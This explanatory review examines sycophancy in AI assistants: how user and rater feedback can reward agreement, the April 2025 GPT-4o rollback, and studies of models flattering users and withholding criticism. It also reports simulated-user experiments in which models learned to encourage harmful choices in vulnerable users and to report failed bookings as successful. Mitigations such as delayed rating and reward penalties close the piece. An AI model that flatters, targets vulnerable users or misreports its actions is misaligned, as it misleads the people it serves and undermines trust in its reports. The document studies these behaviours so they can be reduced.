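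The participants who imagined a conflict had to answer as if they were the user, much like the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, so they were not independent raters either. None of the three experiments asked people for their own judgment of a reply to someone else.

Each participant also rated only one reply, so the results don't show how often a sycophantic reply would win a direct comparison. The study included no neutral reply; Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as supportive. The ratings therefore combine a liking for support with a dislike of criticism, and a developer would need to separate the two to know how people would rate a tactful correction.

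Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests self-agreement. People who say this probably think the reply is correct and are not knowingly rewarding flattery. In the second experiment, sycophantic replies also had a stronger effect on people who considered the source more objective.

In the second experiment, all the replies came from AI, but Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher. They may have been more polite about a person's advice or trusted it more. Sycophancy had a similar effect on the ratings whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

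### Separating the rater's belief from the rater's stake

A direct test would have users and strangers judge the same answers to the same prompts. Researchers could recruit people who hold a false belief, let them ask an assistant about it, and record which of two answers they prefer. They would then ask strangers what they believe about the subject before having them judge the same pair.

Suppose the results looked like this, with invented figures:

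| Rater | Chooses the agreeing answer |
|---|---|
| User who wrote the prompt | 70% |
| Stranger who holds the same belief | 60% |
| Stranger who doesn't hold the belief | 35% |
| Stranger who doesn't hold the belief and can't see the user's view | 25% |

Among strangers who can see the user's view, the 25-point difference between those who share it and those who don't would suggest self-agreement, meaning that raters favor answers that match their own views. The extra ten points among users would come from their stake in the conversation, perhaps including their enjoyment of praise. Hiding the user's view from strangers who don't share it reduces agreement by another ten points. That could be because strangers who see the view are being kind to the user, or because they treat the view as evidence. To tell these apart, the researchers could give some strangers the correct answer before they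 rate. Any remaining effect of seeing the user's view would probably come from kindness.

People who hold a false belief may differ from others in ways such as education or trust in AI, so the researchers would need to adjust for these differences. They should also include answers to people whose beliefs are true, as in the proposed experiment on named raters.

### What strangers miss

Even if author-coupled labelling makes models more sycophantic, independent labelling has a drawback. Independent raters have to guess from a transcript what the user wanted and whether they got it, which the user already knows. Several studies have measured how accurate these guesses are.

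Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, used a collection of conversations with four chatbots designed to show empathy, which the participants had rated immediately afterwards. The researchers then paid outsiders to read and rate the transcripts, with three outsiders for each task. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The participants' ratings of the chatbots depended on whether the conversation was about a happy or an unhappy situation, but the outsiders' did not.

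This result is as much evidence of unreliable rating as of private knowledge. The outsiders' agreement with one another on overall quality was only 0.11, on a measure where 0 is the level expected by chance. If individual ratings are that unreliable, an average of three can't be expected to correlate much above 0.5 with anything. When Svikhnushina and Pu gave the same task to GPT-4 with detailed instructions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, so the transcripts contained useful information that the human outsiders had missed. The participants had also been acting out situations that the researchers assigned, so they had fewer private needs for an outsider to miss.

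Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, asked people to discuss their own emotional experiences or a factual topic with GPT-4o or a Llama model. The correlation between users' and outsiders' preference ratings was 0.35 for factual topics and 0.14 for emotional experiences, though the lower figure could be due to chance. Outsiders rated about 50 conversations of each kind, too few to be sure that they understand users less well when the subject is emotional.

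Users also liked conversations more when the assistant seemed to speak like them. This impression correlated with their preference at 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. Outsiders' judgments of how similar the speaking styles were had no clear relationship to the users' own. Users may have felt a similarity because they were already enjoying the conversation. Either way, their ratings reflected a sense of rapport that outsiders did not detect. A developer might reasonably want to reward that rapport in some products but not in others.

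In a third study, *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 users in China asked real questions whenever they needed information over 45 days. People with access to search engines acted as the assistant. Outsiders later read the conversations and tried to rate them from 0 to 4 as the user would. Their median rating matched the user's in only a third of the conversations, or 62% when "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" were treated as the same rating.

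As with the skating judges, close agreement among the outsiders did not mean they were right. Reviewing their ratings and discussing their disagreements made them more consistent but not much more accurate. Afterward, they agreed with one another almost perfectly but still matched the user's exact rating in fewer than 40% of conversations.

Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the user's and outsiders' ratings differed by at least two points. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. The most common complaint was that the replies were too short to be useful. Other complaints were that the assistant took too long to answer, sounded aggressive or gave outdated information. Outsiders had little way of knowing how long a wait felt to the user or whether the user already knew what the assistant said.

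These users were not easy to please, so being the user does not make someone a lenient rater in general. If users reward sycophancy more than strangers do, it must be because they like agreement or support in particular. The study can't show whether they do, because Chu and colleagues measured satisfaction with information, not reactions to a correction.

Independent raters may also have trouble separating one quality from another. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers rated 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. The average of about five ratings per conversation had a reliability of 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.30 even for accuracy. This is a concern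 for projects such as InstructGPT, which collected just one contractor's label for most comparisons.

Müller and colleagues also found that ratings of many supposedly different qualities rose and fell together, as if raters had formed one overall impression and repeated it. If this also happens with AI answers, a stranger who likes a reply's friendly tone may rate it as more accurate too. The study used conversations between two people and had no ratings from them for comparison, so it measures how much outsiders agree with each other, not how well they understand the user.

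### Strangers can also overlook agreement

Having people other than the user rate replies would reduce sycophancy only if those raters noticed inappropriate agreement and preferred something else. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested this with replies to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. They asked GPT-5.6 to answer each post in its ordinary style, as a close friend, and as a therapist. They then distinguished between soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened or who was to blame.

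The friend and therapist versions were both more soothing than the ordinary one. The friend version endorsed the person's account more and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist version did the reverse. Endorsements were usually calm. The friend version agreed more with the person's interpretation and moral judgment but did not reliably intensify their emotions.

Ninety-four members of the public who had not written the posts then rated 90 of the replies. Two clinically trained experts had also assessed part of this sample. Both experts identified endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the public raters noticed it in 18 of them (60%), compared with 86% of the instances of soothing. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate for endorsement could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

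The raters also found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ordinary replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. Strangers neither clearly rewarded the extra endorsement nor penalised it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people preferred support when the alternative was criticism. The replies that Chi and colleagues used differed more subtly from one another, and even the more challenging ones were comforting.

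Endorsement is not always a mistake, since some people who complain about mistreatment have been mistreated. Even the experts had difficulty judging endorsement, and they agreed less about it than about soothing or offering alternatives. Chi and colleagues did not ask the people who wrote the posts to rate the replies, so the study doesn't show whether those people would have noticed more or less.

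### Different questions for users and strangers

The case for having users rate responses is strongest when the rating is about their own needs. For example, a person who asks for a short explanation knows whether the response was short enough.

Users are in a weaker position to rate replies about whether they themselves are mistaken. Someone who argued with a friend knows more about the argument than a stranger does, but may leave out the friend's side and is poorly placed to judge their own conduct. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, but participants rated them higher. A stranger has less at stake but sees only the user's account, so someone who hears both sides would be a better judge than either the user or the stranger.

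## Do models trained on feedback favour the user in the conversation?

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies in their own conversations, so training on those clicks could make a model more agreeable. OpenAI added this kind of data to its training in April 2025 and had to withdraw the resulting model within days. Researchers have since trained models on real users' reactions and measured what changed. Others have tested finished models by presenting the same story twice, once as the user's own and once as somebody else's, which is the nearest equivalent to removing the audience.

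### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had recognised a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

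In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, published three days later, was longer and more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory (details that ChatGPT keeps about a user). One change was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought they might all have contributed to the sycophancy once combined. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

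Two changes that are harmless on their own can together make training favour agreeing with the user over correcting them. Suppose the original rewards score corrections 0.6 points above agreeing answers, a reward tilt of −0.6, and each change raises the tilt by 0.4. Either change alone brings the tilt to −0.2, so training still favours correction, but both together bring it to +0.2, which favours agreement. A developer who tested each change separately would miss this reversal.

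OpenAI attributes only part of the failure to user feedback. It says feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift, but gives no estimate of how much. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory does so generally. Retraining the model with every change except the thumbs signal would have isolated that signal's effect, but neither account includes such a comparison.

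Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and tried the model on a small number of users. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

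The user trial was a weak safeguard because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the new reward signal was also based on. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, even if people are approving of flattery. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process.

### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of user reactions more cleanly. Researchers at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, a reaction users give to only about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training, and randomly assigned users to one of the three.

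| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The model gained them by becoming more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often add a heart to a friendly farewell, so the most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished the conversation.

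Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so training on hearts did little to reward accuracy. Their main results cover hearts, helpfulness, safety and tone. A cheerful reply is not necessarily sycophantic, and these results don't show whether the model agreed more often with people who were mistaken.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy. In 2023, 1,500 people wrote prompts and scored the replies of several models. The researchers used these scores to train a small Llama model further with direct preference optimization. One version learned from everyone's pooled scores, and another also adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of the participants talked with both versions and two comparison models, without knowing which was which.

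An AI grader scored the replies for sycophancy from 1 to 10, based on excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. The models trained on participants' scores were 0.50 points more sycophantic than the others. Among replies of equal length that were similar in other respects, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale for each extra point of sycophancy.

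Together these figures imply that the added sycophancy raised ratings by only about one point. The trained models also gave more specific answers, which by the same calculation raised ratings by about two points, and longer ones, which people also liked. The pooled model was rated 4.3 points higher than the original and the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the original, so most of their appeal came from something other than sycophancy.

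This is fairly direct evidence that training on real people's ratings of their own conversations can make a model more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues did not train a comparison model on strangers' ratings of the same replies, so it's unclear whether rating one's own conversation was the reason.

### Simulated users who reward harm

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Others gave political opinions, asked whether to try something risky, or requested a booking that the software could not complete. The model learned to encourage the harmful choices, to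 agree with extreme political views and to report failed bookings as successful.

The model also learned to treat users differently. In one version, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between it and the original model. Even if a model gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user, 98 out of 100 conversations would look normal.

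Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. When users do the rating, the model can use whatever they reveal about themselves to predict what they will rate highly. A model trained on user feedback therefore has more opportunity to adapt to its audience than one trained on paid raters' labels.

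The researchers set up the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common they are. Kirk and colleagues also found that simulation predicted individual preferences poorly. When GPT-4o played each of their participants, it picked the real participant's favourite among the four models 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This rose to 40% when it read the participant's own conversations. However, simulated and real participants rewarded sycophancy about equally, so simulation may be more reliable on this point than on individual tastes.

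A later study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), also used simulated audiences, in this case customers, voters and social media users. Training models to win over customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even when the models were told to stay truthful. These models were competing to persuade an audience rather than answering a user's question, so the result concerns deception more than sycophancy.

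### Sycophancy before preference training

Training on approval can make a model more sycophantic, but it isn't necessarily the main source of sycophancy in ordinary assistants. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two of the models also went through a final stage that rewarded answers for passing a program's check.

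The table averages the results for the three models.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3 changed more in the final stage, even though that stage relied on checkable answers rather than anyone's approval. Its rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 82% to 94% during that stage.

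This is strong evidence that preference labels were not the main cause in these three models. But larger commercial assistants are trained on different data, and perhaps more heavily, and the GPT-4o incident suggests that a single update can make a noticeable difference. Human approval may also influence instruction tuning. OpenAI says that its example answers come from people or from existing models. If an existing assistant learned to flatter users from its raters' feedback, a new model trained on its answers could learn to do the same before any preference training.

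### The same story with the user present and absent

Stage-by-stage tests show when sycophancy appears but not whether a model is reacting to the user, since an assistant may accept a user's false claim because it lacks the correct information. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, addressed this by comparing each model's verdict on a story about someone else with its reply to a user who told the same story.

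The researchers used 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. When asked to evaluate "the narrator's actions", a model called them highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the post came from the user, the model replied only that it might have been better to disclose the connection. When the model also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, it replied that some satisfaction was understandable.

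The researchers kept every word of the post the same, so a change in the verdict must come from how they presented the post. In football, by contrast, an empty stadium may change how the teams play as well as how the referee judges them.

All seven models were more lenient towards the user than towards the narrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the smallest gap, criticised the narrator in 188 of the 200 posts but withheld that criticism from the user in 52 of those 188 (27.7%). GPT-5 withheld 40.6% of its critical verdicts and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare. GPT-5 cleared the narrator in 57 posts and criticised the user in only two of those, so random variation between answers can't explain the pattern.

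The two conditions differed in more than the audience, however. The researchers asked the model to evaluate the narrator in one, but sent the user's post without any added request in the other. A model might comment less on someone's conduct just because it wasn't asked to evaluate it. The measure also counts a reply as clearing the user if it doesn't imply wrongdoing, so some of the replies counted this way offered no judgment rather than approving of the user's conduct. A fairer comparison would end both versions with the same question, such as "Was this wrong?"

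Across 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, models that disagreed with an opinion when it belonged to someone else almost never endorsed it when it came from the user. Instead, they more often partly agreed, and they also often avoided taking a position. Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8% of such cases, compared with 17.6% for Claude and 13.2% for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues then added a line about the user's recent mood. In the stories about conduct, this widened the gap further for all seven models. Loneliness had the largest average effect, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3, and joy had the smallest, at 7.8. A joyful user has no obvious need for protection, so sympathy for vulnerable people can explain only part of the effect. Any personal detail may make the model treat the exchange more like a friendly conversation.

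How a model learned of the user's mood also mattered. Claude's behaviour changed little when the system prompt stated the mood. But when users said in the conversation that they were distressed, the share of critical verdicts it withheld was 16 percentage points higher than when they mentioned no mood.

### What a model knows about the user

Many assistants now store details about their users. This gives the model more information about the person it is talking to, but doesn't make that person any more or less present in the conversation.

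Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten short requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Each request ended by asking for a verdict, with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

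The first column of figures shows how often this happened when the model had no other information. The other columns show the change, in percentage points, when the model also received unrelated conversations, a student's own conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no significant increase | +2 | +33 |
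| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant increase | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

In three of the five models, the profiles had a much larger effect than the conversations they summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because each profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. A model might treat this as a request to be supportive. In some models, unrelated conversations also increased sycophancy almost as much as the student's own conversations did, so part of the effect does not depend on information about the user.

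Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these possibilities more carefully in the last part of their study for Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. Fourteen models replied with and without extra context. The table shows how the context changed the average rate of inappropriate agreement.

| Context before the message | Change in percentage points |
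|---|---|
| Profile of the person who wrote it | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35, possibly chance |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with the person who wrote it | +1.70 |
| Long conversation with a different person | +2.2 |

The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A stranger's profile made little or no difference, so the models must have been using information specific to the user. But a chat with someone else had at least as much effect as a chat with the user, while a technical discussion had none, so sociable conversation may encourage agreement whoever it is with.

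If models cater to users' known wishes, they should agree most with people who want agreement, but the evidence for this is mixed. Without added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled unwillingness to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages that welcomed it. But adding a user's profile had only a slightly larger effect when the profile suggested that the user wanted validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the profile result as descriptive because they did not vary the desire for validation experimentally.

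The invented users are a limitation because each message was written to get a model to agree with one particular person. Real profiles are less complete and often irrelevant to the question. The 6.97-point increase measures how sensitive models are to a well-matched profile, not how much memory features increase sycophancy in everyday use.

### Where a model could learn to favour the user

When a model criticises a story about a stranger but withholds the same criticism from the user, a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because the model had enough to make the criticism in the first case.

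The gap doesn't show where the model learned to make the distinction. People are usually more tactful to someone's face than behind their back, so a model could learn this from ordinary text. It could also learn it from example answers or preference labels, but even then the gap wouldn't show that raters had been under pressure.

Developers can also encourage agreement without using human raters. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warmer made more errors, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a false belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had another model write the scoring rules. One rule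 for social harmony favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, slightly more than the 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rules.

If a model judged the user and strangers equally favourably, that would not prove its raters were free of pressure. Contractors who think their client likes positive answers might choose them for every prompt. The trained model might then be too generous to both the user and strangers, with no difference between its verdicts.

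Running the test by Li and colleagues on each training stage that Yang and colleagues examined would help locate the source of the gap. If the gap were already present after instruction tuning, preference labels could not have created it. If it grew during preference training, the labels would be a plausible cause of the increase.

### Measurements in late 2026

The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, published in October 2026, includes Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the figures apply better to assistants from early 2026 than to those available in December.

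Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with an average of about 22%. Claude models were among those close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 24.3% of the time, slightly more than the average for the other models, although several of those were much older. With a matching profile, its rate rose to 33.6% and the average for all the models rose to about 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the replies, but the researchers found no sign that it graded its own leniently.

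A model with a low rate on that test may still not be candid about the user's own conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the seven models that Li and colleagues tested on Reddit stories, but it withheld more than a quarter of its criticisms from the user. In the study by Jain and colleagues, memory profiles didn't affect GPT-5.1, but it failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 41% of its replies even without a profile.

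The Meta study also switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Many people now use assistants with reasoning switched on. Reasoning could help a model notice a user's mistake, or it could help the model justify agreeing. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to encourage harmful choices almost always produced reasoning that defended those choices, usually by claiming they were good for the user.

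## What changes to rating would reduce the pressure?

A rater may favour an answer that agrees with the user to please the user, the client or colleagues, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Each remedy addresses only some of these causes, and a change that improves ratings on one kind of question can make them worse on another. For example, hiding a rater's choices from the client makes it harder for the rater to please the client. This helps if the client wants independent evidence, but is self-defeating if the client wants raters to apply its own policy.

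### Deciding what raters are for

Coyne argues that a developer should decide what role raters have before choosing a method. Raters may extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. The table lists Coyne's recommendations for four kinds of question.

| Question | Rater's role | Suitable raters | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extend the designers' judgment | People who can predict the designers' choices | Comparison with the designers' own labels |
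| Is the advice about a medicine's dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between raters |
| Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a song? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | No agreement test, since people will differ |
| Should the assistant take sides in a political controversy? | Authority | A random, representative sample | No agreement test |

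Raters can appropriately defer to the client on tone, because a company is entitled to decide how its product sounds. In the other three cases, deferring spoils the ratings.

Raters judging a reply to a mistaken user have to consider at least whether the user's belief is false and how gently the reply should say so. If they only pick the better answer, they have to combine these judgments, so a reply that makes a false statement can win because its tone is kind. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that the instructions didn't make clear whose standards to apply.

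Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each quality, with its own raters, instructions and checks. An expert could rate accuracy while someone else rates tone. Using different people matters because one person's ratings of supposedly different qualities tend to rise and fall together, as Müller and colleagues found. Separate processes cost more, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. Coyne leaves open whether confusion about raters' roles helps explain sycophancy.

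### Changing who rates and who can see the ratings

When independent labellers rate answers instead of users, the user's own stake in the answer no longer affects the rating. This might make models less sycophantic, but nobody has tested whether it does. Independent labellers also often misjudge what the user needed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative group of raters. This dilutes any belief or habit that a small team shares, though the raters still have an audience. In their comparison, the preference for agreement was weakest in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries, although that project also differed from the others in many other ways. A wider group won't help with a bias that nearly everyone has, such as kindness to the user. The developer would also lose some of the group's variety if it removed raters who often disagree with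 the majority.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest rebalancing the labels. Suppose users are right in 90% of the comparisons, and raters choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time when the user is right and 35% when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn that agreement wins 75.5% of the time, which gives a reward tilt of 1.13. If the developer gives true and false claims equal weight, agreement wins 57.5% of the time and the tilt falls to 0.30. The model still scores agreement higher because rebalancing doesn't enable it to distinguish true claims from false ones. Rebalancing also requires somebody to check the users' claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced labels, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

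Keeping ratings private removes the client or colleagues as an audience, depending on who can no longer see them. Evidence from other kinds of judges is mixed. Employers rated freelancers more candidly in private, but anonymity did not make skating judges fairer. Privacy also makes careless rating harder to detect.

When experts check ratings, raters still have an audience, but they are rewarded for accuracy instead of agreement with colleagues. Expert checks are expensive, however, and much of the advice people seek has no verified answer to check ratings against.

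### Video review in football

Football has introduced something similar to an expert check. Since 2017, many competitions have used video assistant referees, officials who watch replays away from the pitch and alert the referee to clear mistakes. They review goals, penalties, straight red cards and mistaken identity. The referee in front of the crowd still makes the final decision.

Video review makes these decisions more accurate. Rogerson, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage*, cite a study of 13 competitions in which accuracy rose from 92.1% to 98.3%. But their own analysis of 9,076 matches in 20 competitions found no reduction in home advantage. In the 16 club competitions, the home team's average lead shrank by only 0.02 goals per match, which could easily be chance. *Video Assistant Referee and Home Field Advantage*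 used differences in when 16 countries introduced the system, and also found a negligible effect.

Much of home advantage has nothing to do with referees, so these results don't show that referee bias survived. Studies of referees' decisions are more relevant. In *Monitoring experts*, Holder, Ehrmann and König (2021) examined German and Italian matches that included a penalty or red card, in the two seasons before and after the change. Before the change, referees in Italy added about eight seconds less stoppage time when the home team was narrowly ahead than when it was narrowly behind. Afterwards, the difference was about one second.

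Holder and colleagues conclude that the bias in stoppage time disappeared, but their later estimate has a standard error of about nine seconds, so the bias could have remained as large as before. Video officials don't review stoppage time anyway. Home teams also kept receiving more penalties, which video officials do review. The officials intervened about equally often for home and away teams, so Holder and colleagues suggest that home teams earn more penalties by attacking more.

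*Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?* (Gasparetto and Loktionov, 2023) compares the three seasons before video review was introduced in Brazil with the three seasons after, using 2,279 matches. Before the change, visitors received 0.39 more yellow cards per match than home teams. Afterward, the gap was 0.06. The researchers describe the bias as "diminished, but still present". However, video officials don't review ordinary yellow cards, and the later period included the pandemic, when many matches had no crowd. The home team's lead in penalties, which video officials do review, hardly changed.

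In Turkey, referees continued to favour home teams after the introduction of video assistant referees. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction* attributes this to the many minor decisions still left to the referee, because video officials correct only clear and obvious errors.

An expert check on AI ratings could have the same weakness. An expert who corrected only the labels that rewarded false statements would not correct a rater's preference for flattery or for taking the user's side in a quarrel.

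### Rating after the consequences are known

Users usually rate advice before they find out whether it was good. A shopping assistant can therefore earn a high rating by saying that a television has a feature it lacks. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing raters the real or simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it.

They tested this with simulated customers. Each customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot had access to. The customer then chose a product or bought nothing. In one version of the training, a larger language model playing the customer compared two conversations straight away. In the other, it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. The program that simulates the outcome doesn't need the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't get a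 better rating by raising the customer's hopes.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
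| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both chatbots at first. A developer who asked only for immediate ratings would have seen no difference between a chatbot that served customers well and one that left most buyers wanting to return the product.

The 200 participants didn't supply the training labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people's own delayed ratings would train a model. They also had assigned requirements and weren't spending their own money. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker than the evidence on false claims about products. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, the one trained on delayed ratings 0.667 and the original model 0.685.

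Delayed rating gives the rater evidence that can outweigh the appeal of a pleasing answer, though it doesn't remove an audience. It works well when the outcome is clear, but someone who believes that muscle can turn into fat may never encounter a consequence that corrects the mistake. The outcome of advice about a quarrel may take months to appear and depends on the other person. Simulating the outcome would be faster, but a model that tends to favor the user will predict that the user's plan succeeds. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

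### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

A developer can also leave the ratings as they are and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ (lambda), from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief.

The size of the penalty follows from the rule that training multiplies each answer's probability by its weight, e^(β × reward), and then rescales the results. Subtracting λ from the reward multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ). If *m₁* is the average weight of agreeing answers before the penalty and *m₀* is the average weight of corrections, the trained model's odds of agreeing are

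base odds × (m₁ / m₀) × e^(−βλ)

Training leaves the rate of agreement unchanged if the last two terms multiply to 1. Solving for the penalty gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If *m₁* is smaller than *m₀*, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

The penalty shrinks the weight of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the model ranks corrections against each other. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model does, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

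In the simplest example, where every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points above every correction, the penalty is 0.2 whatever the strength of training. The penalty is harder to choose when a few agreeing answers are unusually persuasive, because it then depends on how strong the training is. In the invented example where one agreeing answer in 20 is unusually persuasive, the formula gives a penalty of zero at strength 1, 0.40 at strength 5 and 0.70 at strength 10. The average scores in that example favour correction, so a developer who looked only at them would apply no penalty, even though strong training would make the model much more agreeable.

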